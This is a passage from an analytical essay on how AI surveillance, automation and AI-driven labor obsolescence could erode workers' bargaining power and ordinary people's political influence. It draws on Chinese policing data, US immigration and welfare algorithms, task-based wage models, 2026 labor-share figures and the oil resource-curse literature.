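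This second result is less secure than the first. Although the weather is random, the purchases are not, and police who buy facial recognition may also become tougher in ways that don't appear in contracts. The researchers checked for other explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and none accounted for the result. But the main estimate is barely distinguishable from chance, and it concerns scattered local incidents rather than a national crisis. The researchers also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

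Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. So AI may have replaced some patrol officers as well as people who watch screens, but the departments still needed police.

The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Many were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to begin exporting. Repression thus helped pay for better products that other governments could buy, so spending on surveillance can lead to more surveillance. The data end in 2020, before police could add language models to their cameras, so the effect today could be larger.

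### Coercion by inaccurate systems

China was an autocracy before its police bought these surveillance tools. In the United States, courts and elections limit what officials can do with similar tools, but the critics argue that these limits often fail to protect the people with the least power.

Brennan and colleagues' main example is immigration enforcement. They describe a database that the software company Palantir built for ICE, which lets agents search for people by employer, bankruptcy filings or physical features and helps them decide whom to arrest in raids. A planned successor would reportedly add data from the tax, health and Social Security agencies. Another agency uses software to flag asylum applications as fraudulent, and such tools often misjudge text by non-native English speakers. A wrong finding of fraud can lead to deportation or a lifetime ban from the country. ICE also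 used a risk score to help decide whom to detain, and at several points it set the score so that it would not recommend release for anyone. ICE was sued over this in 2020.

The government has a case too. A single immigration file can run to thousands of pages, some applications are fraudulent, and voters may want the law enforced. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has published principles for using AI responsibly. But according to Brennan and colleagues, immigration advocates said that the department routinely evades these principles and that many of its tools became public only through court filings.

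The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Elon Musk ran for the Trump administration, went further in combining the government's data. Its staff gained access to tax data, credit histories and Social Security payments. Its officials said they were modernizing federal technology, and that AI could find fraud, suggest budget cuts and identify which jobs were essential. Brennan and colleagues call DOGE a power grab with AI as the excuse, whether or not it used much AI. A president can legitimately ask agencies to share data to catch fraud, but the same combined records would also let an official look up a political opponent.

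DOGE was much less successful at doing without officials. Tens of thousands of civil servants lost their jobs. After the Social Security Administration cut its workforce by 12 percent, its website reportedly crashed and callers waited more than four hours. DOGE had to rehire some of the people it had fired. Its record shows that a government can centralize its data in months and still depend on the people who run its services. AI has improved greatly since then, though, so software might be able to do those jobs now.

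Welfare systems support the critics' point that AI can do harm even when it works badly. Michigan spent $47 million on software to detect benefit fraud and accused more than 60,000 residents, but 70 percent of the software's findings were wrong. A Dutch system that treated nationality as a risk factor led to false findings of fraud against tens of thousands of people claiming child care benefits. Many lost their benefits or faced harsh penalties. People often cannot contest such a decision because they don't know that software made it, or on what grounds. An agency with a target for arrests or savings may also have little reason to fix the errors, since a wrongful arrest counts towards the target too.

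The critics are right that inaccurate AI already does plenty of harm, but political control depends more on accuracy. Suppose the police punish 30 percent of dissidents and 1 percent of everyone else. Dissent then raises a person's risk of punishment by 29 percentage points, which is a strong reason to keep quiet. If careless software leads the police to punish 20 percent of everyone else, dissent adds only 10 points, and people gain less by obeying. Some may still be frightened into avoiding anything that could attract attention. But a ruler who wants obedience has good reason to want accurate surveillance, and so stands to gain from better AI.

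### Why a watchful state still needs loyal people

East Germany faced two great crises, and better surveillance would have helped the regime far more in the first. In June 1953 a strike by construction workers in Berlin spread across the country overnight and took the Stasi completely by surprise. Soviet tanks saved the regime, and the Stasi then built up its network of informers so that it would never again miss the early signs.

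By 1989 the Stasi's analysts knew that discontent was growing, although they underestimated the civil rights movement. According to the Bundesarchiv, the Stasi feared that harsh repression would bring factory workers into the protests, and the ruling party's leaders refused even to consider a state of emergency. Stasi officers were heavily armed, but they did not fight to keep the Berlin Wall closed, to hold their offices when citizens occupied them, or to stop the government from dissolving their ministry.

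A simple model separates the two problems. Let *d* be the chance that surveillance breaks up a protest movement early, and *s* the chance that police and soldiers crush it if it grows. The regime falls only if both fail, with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*). If *d* is 50 percent and *s* is 80 percent, each crisis has a 10 percent chance of bringing the regime down, and the regime has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten crises. If better surveillance raises *d* to 90 percent, the risk per crisis drops to 2 percent and the chance of surviving ten rises to about 82 percent. The regime lasts much longer, but it still depends on its enforcers whenever surveillance fails. If *s* were 100 percent, no protest could bring it down, even with poor surveillance.

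Surveillance can also raise *s*, because a ruler can use it on the enforcers. An officer who wants to refuse an order needs to know whether colleagues will refuse too, and a state that reads officers' messages can remove the first one who asks. The Stasi did this without AI. It vetted judges and prosecutors and watched former employees for the rest of their lives, and officers who made contact with the West risked execution. With AI to interpret the surveillance data, a ruler could do this to every official at once and rely more on their fear than on their loyalty.

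Yet a ruler still needs frightened officials to carry out orders, including orders to arrest an officer who refuses and then that officer's friends. Fear can also disappear everywhere at once. On November 13, 1989, the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, spoke so helplessly in parliament that his own staff were ashamed and angry. Three weeks later, protesters walked into Stasi offices without meeting armed resistance.

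Ruling without anyone's cooperation would therefore require something that surveillance does not provide, such as machines that do the work of soldiers and officials and obey only the ruler. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people through AI surveillance as catastrophic, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as existential, meaning that humanity could never recover. Surveillance alone could bring about the catastrophic outcome, but the existential one is much less likely while people can still refuse to enforce the regime's orders.

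Backsliding would require fewer further steps. Elected leaders already command the police and have legal access to government records. They would need to turn these against opponents and weaken the courts and inspectors who might stop them. Surveillance tools have already been used politically. Brennan and colleagues report that the US Postal Inspection Service used Clearview, a facial-recognition product, to target Black Lives Matter protesters. A more serious warning would be if agencies began searching tax or welfare records for judges, journalists or rival candidates, or if officials lost the power to refuse such requests. Buying more cameras would not by itself lead to either.

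More surveillance probably makes a sudden coup by an outsider less likely. Plotters outside the government lack its records and police, and they have to recruit people whose messages the state may be reading. But someone who already has access to the surveillance system, such as a security chief or a trusted supplier, could use it to find out which officials might resist. DOGE showed how quickly a small team can gain access to the records of many agencies, but it had the president's backing.

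## Labor: from weaker bargaining to work that needs no people

Employers, like rulers, depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. The critics argue that AI lets employers get the same work from those people for less money and with less argument. If labor became fully obsolete, employers wouldn't need workers at all. The first situation can lead to the second, because a cheaper machine weakens a worker's bargaining position before it replaces the worker. But wages are a poor warning sign of this change, because in a simple model of automation they keep rising until machines take over the last task, and then they collapse.

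### How AI weakens workers

AI can weaken workers without doing their jobs, if workers believe it might. In late 2024 Klarna, a financial technology company, boasted that its customer-service chatbot could do the work of 700 people. By 2025 it had cut its headcount by 38 percent. Klarna was preparing to go public, so it had reason to impress investors with its savings. Brennan and colleagues think workers are right to fear displacement however well AI works, because companies use the promise of higher productivity to justify cutting jobs or making them worse. The sociologist Alex Hanna called AI "a cudgel against the working class" in an interview for Hayes's *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (2026). Hayes, the host, said some people have already lost work to AI, but companies far more often use it to watch, control and devalue workers.

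Much of this happens through algorithmic management, in which software sets the pace of work and disciplines people who fall behind. According to Brennan and colleagues, Amazon tracks its warehouse workers to the minute. It can fire anyone who has thirty minutes of "time off task" on three separate days in a year, which includes going to the restroom or helping a colleague lift a heavy package. A US Senate investigation found that Amazon's warehouse workers were almost twice as likely to be injured as other warehouse workers. Some workers describe a cycle in which the required pace becomes unbearable, Amazon fires them, and it later rehires them at the bottom of the pay scale.

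Software can also set pay for each worker individually. Ride-hailing companies offer drivers different amounts for the same work, depending on demand, location and the driver's past behavior. A driver who turns down a low offer may go to the back of a long queue. On some nursing platforms, nurses bid against each other for shifts. Of the eleven largest platform companies in one review, only one ensured that its workers earned the federal minimum wage.

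Deskilling also weakens workers because when a job takes less skill, more people can do it, and the employer can replace anyone who asks for a raise. Brennan and colleagues say employers undercut software engineers' trade by pressing them to write more code faster with AI assistants. AI systems also rely on poorly paid people whom customers rarely see, such as those who clean the data and check the output.

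The critics don't think technology has to have these effects. Factories automated many machine tools around the Second World War, yet wages grew, demand for workers increased, and labor's share of national income held steady. Brennan and colleagues credit strong unions, federal policy, and companies that shared profits and paid for training to avoid strikes. But a strike could hurt those companies because they still needed people to run the machines.

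### From a worse bargain to no bargain

Suppose an hour of somebody's work is worth $50 to an employer, and the worker could earn $20 elsewhere. Both gain from any wage between those figures, and if they split the difference the wage is $35. Now suppose a machine could do the work for $40 an hour. The employer will no longer pay more than $40, so splitting the difference gives a wage of $30. The worker loses $5 an hour even though the employer never uses the machine, and would lose as much if the machine didn't exist but the worker believed it did. Surveillance can push the wage lower still, for example if the employer learns from software that this worker would accept $22.

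If the machine's cost falls to $15, no wage suits both the employer and the worker, because the worker won't accept less than $20. The same fall in cost that let the employer threaten to replace the worker now makes it worthwhile to do so. This part of the critics' mechanism does lead towards obsolescence if it continues.

When a company replaces its own staff with machines, labor as a whole doesn't become obsolete, because the worker can still take the $20 job. That would happen only if machines also did that job, and every other, for less than a person could live on, and the company has no control over whether they do.

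The other parts of the mechanism are less directly connected to obsolescence. Close tracking of workers, like the overwork of the farmer's horse, would end once the employer no longer needed them. Low pay can even delay automation. If algorithmic management pushes the wage from $30 down to $20, a machine that does the same work for $25 is no longer worth buying. But splitting a job into small measured steps makes it easier to automate, and records of how people perform each step can train the machine that replaces them. Which effect is stronger probably varies from job to job.

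### A Marxist case for obsolescence

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff ask whether capitalism could do without workers, while most critics on the left address only exploitation. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, they accuse several fellow left-wing writers, including Astra Taylor in her essay *The Automation Charade*, of "minimizing" AI by dwelling on the people still hidden inside supposedly automatic systems. They agree that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but think this view leads those writers to underestimate what the technology can do.

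Dyer-Witheford and colleagues see hidden work as a stage in the development of AI. Today's systems need large amounts of data that people produce and clean, often for little money. But the aim, they write, is a level of automation that gives capital "unprecedented independence from labour." Everyone in the industry, from data scientists to data cleaners, may be helping to eliminate their own jobs. AI would become basic equipment for the whole economy, as railroads did in the nineteenth century, and AGI might leave humanity as "outdated hardware." According to the bookseller Powell's synopsis of their book, only a communist revolution could prevent this.

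This prediction is particularly hard for a Marxist to accept, because Marx held that profit comes from human labor, which seems to make a capitalism without workers impossible. According to Khreiche, the book uses research on animals and examples from machine learning to challenge Marx's assumption that people are so different from everything else. It cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as evidence that creativity isn't uniquely human.

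The book is right that capitalism gives companies a motive to make workers obsolete. A company that does the same work with fewer people can undercut its rivals, so each has a reason to automate whether or not anyone wants a world without work. The objection that employers need workers and so would never let them become obsolete fails because no single employer makes that choice. But the motive has existed for two centuries, and for most of that time employment and wages grew. Whether workers become obsolete therefore depends on why automation used to raise wages and whether it would still do so if machines could do everything.

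### Ninety tasks, then the last ten

Economists usually study automation with a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that many later papers use. In this model, automating a task pushes wages down because the people it displaces compete for other work. It also pushes wages up, because cheaper production lets the economy produce more, which increases demand for people in the tasks that machines can't yet do.

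In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers make one product. Each unit requires an hour of work on each of 100 tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. Any worker can do any task. Together, the workers make one unit an hour, which sells for $2,000, and each worker earns $20 an hour.

Suppose machines can now do 90 of the tasks as fast as people, at $1 an hour and in unlimited numbers. All 100 workers move to the remaining ten tasks, with ten people on each, so output rises to ten units an hour. Each unit costs $90 in machine time and takes ten hours of human work. If it still sells for $2,000 and employers compete for workers, the wage rises to $191 an hour.

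| Tasks automated | Units made per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $20 | 100% |
| 50 | 2 | $39 | 97.5% |
| 90 | 10 | $191 | 95.5% |
| 99 | 100 | $1,901 | 95% |
| 100 | As many as the machines can make | $1 | Close to zero as machines multiply |

With 99 tasks automated, everyone works on the last one and the wage is very high, because nobody can make anything without human help. Once a machine can do the last task, no employer will pay a person more than the $1 a machine costs. An economist who studied only the first 99 steps would see wages rise each time and might conclude that automation is good for workers. The economist would also get almost no warning from the workers' share of income, which stays at about 95 percent until the last task is automated.

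The wage figures assume that employers compete for staff. If employers could instead hold the wage at $20 when machines do 90 tasks, workers would receive $2,000 an hour out of sales of $20,000, or 10 percent. So before full automation, weak bargaining power, which is the critics' subject, can make the workers' share collapse even though workers are still indispensable.

A wage of $1 an hour may also be less bad than it sounds. Once machines do everything, a unit costs $100 to make, and competition should bring its price down from $2,000 to about $100. A dollar then buys a hundredth of a unit, the same as $20 bought at the start. Workers have lost everything they gained from automation, but they can still buy as much of this product as they could before it began. In a real economy, they also have to pay for things that machines can't make more of, such as land. If rent doesn't fall with the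 price of manufactured goods, nobody can live on $1 an hour. Whether labor becomes fully obsolete, or only loses its gains from automation, may therefore depend on whether people and machines compete for land, energy and raw materials.

### How fast wages could fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines take over tasks in an economy with a limited number of machines. In one case, they assume ten units of capital for every unit of labor and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks. As that share grows from about 83 to about 91 percent, wages fall by about 85 percent to their lowest point, while people are still indispensable for the remaining tasks.

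Wages fall early because too many people compete for too few jobs. Suppose the 100-task economy had only 900 machines. When machines do 90 tasks, there are ten machines or ten people for each task, and the two are equally scarce. If engineers automate one more, there are about 11 people for each of the nine remaining tasks, but just under ten machines for each automated one. Some people must then do the same tasks as the machines, for the same return. Building more machines would make human labor scarce again and raise wages, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which can lower wages, and investment in machines.

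Who wins the race depends on how many difficult tasks there are. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the amount of computing a machine needs to do them, and simulate four futures:

- Some tasks are always too hard to automate, and machines take over the rest at a steady pace. Output and wages both rise forever, about as fast as in rich countries over the past century.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth is far faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
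- Machines can do everything within five years, with the same result sooner.
- Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, and a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up.

In the last of these futures, workers might make the opposite mistake and take falling wages as a sign that they were becoming obsolete, when the adjustment was painful but temporary.

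A common reply to such models is that new technology creates new jobs. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI model was a new job, for example, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. If machines can do every such basic task, they can do the new jobs too. That seems right, but the argument is weaker if machines fall short of that point for a long time, since new jobs could then keep drawing on the abilities machines lack.

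Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at where the economy ends up when AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. (Restrepo also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) People may still have jobs and wages, but a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. As the amount of computing grows, this puts a ceiling on labor's share of income:

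labor's share ≤ *H* / (*H* + *Q*)

Here *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all workers, and *Q* is the computing power the economy has. When the two are equal, workers can receive at most half of all income. If *Q* then doubles every year, this maximum share falls below 0.1 percent after ten years. Workers' share can fall without workers becoming poorer, because total wages stay roughly flat while the income of the owners of computing power grows.

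Restrepo even argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and carried on as before. They would produce as much as they used to, so in a competitive economy they would work outside the zone only if their work was worth at least that much there. This argument concerns total wages, so many individuals could still lose. It also assumes that human skill and computing are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. In their model, scarce minerals or other fixed resources can hold back growth and worsen the fall in wages.

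The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If the AI systems exist but computing is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. If computing is plentiful but AI isn't yet capable enough, a job can disappear as soon as a system learns to do it. The people in that occupation lose a wage that was high only because nothing else could do their work. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large premiums for a while. Rapidly rising pay for some specialists might therefore mean that their work is safe, or that it's the next bottleneck companies will try to remove.

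### When substitution is easy

The discussion so far has assumed that every task is necessary. If customers or employers can instead easily replace one kind of work with another, wages can fall long before machines do most jobs. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) finds that wages decline when AI labor is a strong substitute for human labor, and that both can gain when they complement each other.

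Suppose a company pays a person $20 for each complaint settled by telephone. A chatbot can't take calls, but it can settle the same complaint in writing for $5, and customers find this almost as good. The company will now pay a person little more than $5 a call, even though the calls themselves haven't been automated. The workers may find other jobs, but if most human work has cheap substitutes, their other options get worse too.

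Real economies contain both cases. A hospital can't make up for a missing surgeon by hiring more receptionists, but an advertiser can easily replace a photograph with a generated picture. So neither early losses in work like photography nor a wage boom in work like surgery would be good evidence of what will happen in the other.

### Physical work and jobs kept for people

Physical work could keep wages up if robots stay expensive or clumsy while software improves. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy where AI may take over all cognitive work but physical tasks remain costly to automate. Labor then keeps a positive share of income even if computing power grows without limit. In the 100-task economy, ten physical tasks would be enough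 to support a wage of $191.

That figure depends on everyone being able to do the physical tasks. A fifty-year-old accountant may not be able to become a roofer, and those who did would compete with existing roofers. The protection would also end if robots became good and cheap. Restrepo's model already assumes this by counting the energy and machinery for physical work as computing costs.

Society could also reserve jobs for people after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of them, human labor would stay scarce and wages could keep growing even when full automation was technically possible. Restrepo also expects some work to remain human, such as hospitality and live performance, but thinks wages for it can't keep rising forever, because people would turn to machines if it became too expensive. He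 asks whether parents would really refuse a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch.

The two views differ less than they appear to. Most customers who prefer human service will give it up if it costs too much, whereas a law that only a person may act as a judge excludes machines however cheap they are. Laws offer stronger protection, but legislators can repeal them, and workers who no longer matter to the economy may find it harder to prevent a repeal.

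A small sector could support present-day incomes in a much richer economy. Workers now receive about half of US income. If the economy grew tenfold and spent 5 percent of its income on work reserved for people, total pay would be as high as it is today, even though labor's share would have fallen by nine tenths. But the growth would have gone to the owners of machines, and workers would depend on those owners continuing to buy their labor.

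### What the figures show in late 2026

American workers are receiving an unusually small share of national income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). In the official series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, the only year below 50 percent is 1929, at 49.5 percent. The article says the country is on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929, but it would be the second.

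The decline began long before generative AI. The share peaked at 58.4 percent in 1970 and fell to 56.6 percent in 2000 and 52.2 percent in 2014. It recovered to 54.6 percent in 2020, then fell to 51.7 percent in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Revised figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis show a slow decline to 50.9 percent in 2025, so much of the drop since 2022 came in the first three quarters of 2026. The drop of 1.3 percentage points from 2025 equals about $430 billion a year in an economy of about $33 trillion.

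Labor's share of output has also fallen, to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

Workers can receive a smaller share of GDP without earning less. International Business Times reports that domestic profits before tax rose 23.4 percent, far faster than pay. AI may have contributed to those profits without replacing any workers. When companies spend heavily on chips and data centers, the suppliers' profits rise and labor's share falls. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, also names older causes: earlier kinds of automation, globalization and weaker unions. These could explain the long decline better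 than AI can, but they wouldn't by themselves explain a sharp drop in 2026.

Productivity would be a better sign that machines were taking over a large part of the economy's work, since each remaining worker would produce much more. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is healthy growth, but far below the tenfold rise in the 100-task example. Growth for the quarter alone was stronger, at 3.6 percent, and labor costs per unit of output fell 0.7 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Together these figures imply that hourly pay rose about 2.9 percent before inflation, so employers kept part of the gain. A single quarter is too short to show a trend, and productivity can also rise when companies buy better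 equipment or weak ones close.

US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, up from 54,836 in all of 2025, according to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports. Yet employers attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI in October 2026, the fewest of any month that year. AI probably didn't suddenly become less able to replace people, so the monthly numbers may depend on a few large announcements or on which explanation companies prefer. An executive who has to cut staff because of poor sales would rather tell investors about AI. The totals also leave out jobs that companies decide not to fill.

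Young workers would probably feel such decisions first. An employer can stop hiring beginners without firing anyone, and beginners often do the routine work that AI can handle. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. He pointed to evidence that AI was also adding jobs, but saw signs that in some sectors it was replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones.

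It is hard to tell how much of young workers' difficulties are due to AI. Technology companies adopt AI early, but they are also sensitive to interest rates, and many hired heavily during the pandemic, so any of these could explain a fall in their hiring of junior programmers. A study can rule out some of these causes by comparing beginners with experienced staff in the same occupation and company, since a general slump there should affect both. But a company short of money may keep its experienced staff and stop recruiting, with or without AI. The evidence that AI is the cause would be stronger if hiring fell most for the tasks that AI does well, and only after the company began using it for them.

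Evidence from before generative AI is also mixed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes research by Acemoglu and Restrepo that found substantial disruption in local labor markets where industry installed robots. It also describes a European study in which jobs more exposed to AI tended to grow, mainly in highly skilled occupations. Both results fit the task model, in which the same technology can hurt the people it displaces and help those whose work it complements.

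The American figures fit the critics' account better than approaching obsolescence, because workers are getting a smaller share of an economy that still employs them. But the 100-task economy would also have employed everyone until the last task was automated, so these figures can't rule out obsolescence. A more direct test is to follow people who lose their jobs to AI and see whether they find other work, at what wage, and how long before machines can do that work too.

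## From lost economic value to lost political power

Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay and conscripts can desert, so employers and governments have had to take some account of what these people want. Many safety researchers think this is a large part of why ordinary people have political power, and that they could lose it without a coup once machines do the work. The history of states that depend on oil revenue partly supports this view, but it also suggests that a democracy that is already strong when the oil money arrives can survive it.

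### The argument step by step

1. Governments serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service.
2. AI and robots could provide the work, the revenue and the military force instead.
3. A government that no longer depends on its people has less reason to serve them.
4. Votes, courts and protests would not be enough to make it serve them anyway.

If all of this is true, most people lose political power. People who accept the forecast about machines disagree mainly about whether votes, courts and protests would be enough to protect that power.

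The claim about a government's motives is called the intelligence curse. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay now in the series *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI that replaces labor makes human work matter less than factories and data centers, which reduces the incentive to care about people and further entrenches those who already have power.

Suppose schooling a child costs a government $150,000 and raises the taxes that person later pays by $200,000. The government gains $50,000 by schooling the child, even if it cares nothing for children. If machines do every job, the extra taxes disappear and schooling only costs the government money. Much the same is true of hospitals, and of courts that protect small businesses.

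But losing one reason to pay for schools doesn't give this government a reason to close them. If AI made the country ten times richer, the same schools would take half a percent of national income instead of 5 percent, and a government with a little goodwill, or a little fear of voters, might well keep them open. So the intelligence curse is more convincing as an explanation of why people would come to depend on their rulers than as a prediction that their rulers would let them starve.

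### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole of society. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend less on people, with no single seizure of power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, boycott or strike. They also influence them without trying, because institutions run on human work and thought and would eventually fail if they neglected people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more, and that we overlook it because every society has had it.

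Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so companies mostly make what people want. But people have money to spend mainly because they work. If wages disappear, people might still live well on dividends or government payments while having less and less influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

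Ideologies that ruined their believers have tended to die out with the communities that adopted them. That limit weakens if AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas themselves. Human culture could still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach more people, but have little influence over the states they live in.

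Governments depend on people to pay taxes, but also to work as police officers, who can refuse an order, and as officials, who use their own judgment in applying the law. As AI takes over these roles, politicians might keep winning elections while relying on AI to advise them, draft their laws and interpret existing ones.

These changes can reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by automating can lobby for rules that favor more automation and pay for advertising that makes it popular. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, that would solve the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money. The final outcome could come about without anyone wanting it, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Competition pushes companies both to automate and to let AI make decisions, and governments face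 similar pressure from rival states.

All this takes a long time, and AI has to keep improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the mechanisms in such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If AI stalled halfway, employers and governments would still need many people.

### Turning one kind of power into another

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. He defined political power as the state's central control over a territory, and military power as organized force, which a general can turn against the state. People with one kind of power can often use it to get another. A rich company can fund candidates and buy newspapers, a general who seizes the capital also gets the treasury, and a church can make a king legitimate by crowning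 him.

Until now, turning wealth into force has required the cooperation of many people, as ruling a state has. If money could buy obedient machines instead, a rich person could do it with far fewer people in a position to object.

Most ordinary people own little besides their ability to work, which they have turned into political power through unions, labor parties and the vote. If their work loses its value, they will have much less with which to gain political power.

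Kulveit and colleagues treat armed force as part of the state, but it is useful to separate the two, as Mann does. Suppose AI replaces accountants and programmers long before it replaces soldiers. The accountants and programmers lose their economic leverage, but a government that wants to cancel an election still has to rely on human soldiers, who might refuse because some of their relatives are among the people replaced. AI soldiers loyal to the government would remove that obstacle too.

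### Why rulers gave people the vote

Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson explain democracy as a bargain under threat of unrest. A poor majority can threaten revolution only in some years, such as after a lost war or during a slump. The elite could offer money to end the unrest, but everyone expects the payments to stop once the threat passes. Giving people the vote is a more believable promise because it lets them set taxes in later years as well.

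Suppose a revolution would be worth $30,000 to each poor family, after allowing for the danger and destruction, and the elite could pay each family $10,000 a year to prevent it. If the threat is real in only one year out of five, the elite will pay only in those years, or $20,000 over a decade, so the families do better by revolting. With the vote, they can get $10,000 every year, or $100,000 over the decade, and the elite avoids losing everything. If people could threaten revolution every year, the elite would have to keep paying and might never need to offer the vote. If they could never threaten it, they would get neither the money nor the vote.

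In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) cites Acemoglu and Robinson, who describe reforms in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as attempts to head off unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution." But von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, since unarmed citizens can frighten a government with a general strike. Von Knebel's other explanations are better supported. Rulers needed mass armies, and most European countries passed universal suffrage around the time of major wars. Rulers also had to raise taxes to pay for those wars, and citizens wanted a say in return. Finally, industry needed educated workers.

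AI could weaken all of these reasons for granting the vote at once, so it may not matter much which was the most important. Surveillance and armed machines would make revolts less frightening, drones would replace conscripts, and software would replace educated workers. But a government that no longer had these reasons would still have to decide to take the vote away. Courts and parties resist such attempts, and officials may refuse to help. Von Knebel worries that automation also gives elites more to gain from trying, because as a society becomes more unequal, its rich have more to lose to voters who favor redistribution.

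### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its income from selling a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. No state has yet relied on AI for its income, so rentier states are the closest thing to a historical test. If governments are accountable to people because they need their taxes, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Ross offered three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favors, so fewer people demand a say in government. It can also spend more on its security forces. Finally, an economy that grows by pumping oil may never bring about the social changes that tend to lead to democracy, such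 as more education and more specialized jobs.

Hundreds of studies followed. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concluded that oil makes dictatorships last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A pooled analysis of 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy. Some experimental evidence supports the tax explanation. In a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, people monitored officials more closely when the experiment involved taxation, but not when it involved a windfall.

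Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this work in 2011. Something in a country's history might explain both its dependence on oil and its lack of democracy, so they followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006 and statistical models that controlled for each country's permanent characteristics. They found no general tendency for oil to harm democracy. Of 53 states that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected.

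Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data but allowed oil's effect to change around 1980. Most of the earlier years contain little information, because no country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. A few foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalized their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 countries without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 53 states because it had no comparison group. The oil states had become slightly more democratic, but other countries had made much more progress.

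A researcher who picks a turning point after seeing the data can find a pattern that isn't there. Here the result holds for a break in any year from 1982 to 1990, and the nationalizations give an independent reason to expect one. That makes the reply fairly convincing, but it has not ended the dispute. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, write that researchers may be further from consensus than they were a decade earlier.

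If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect dictators when the profits started going to their governments. AI profits now go mainly to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that took over its AI companies, or lived on taxing them, would therefore be closer to a rentier state than AI has made any government so far.

### Norway, Oman and the order of events

When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials and little corruption. It put the income into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, and it is still one of the world's most democratic countries.

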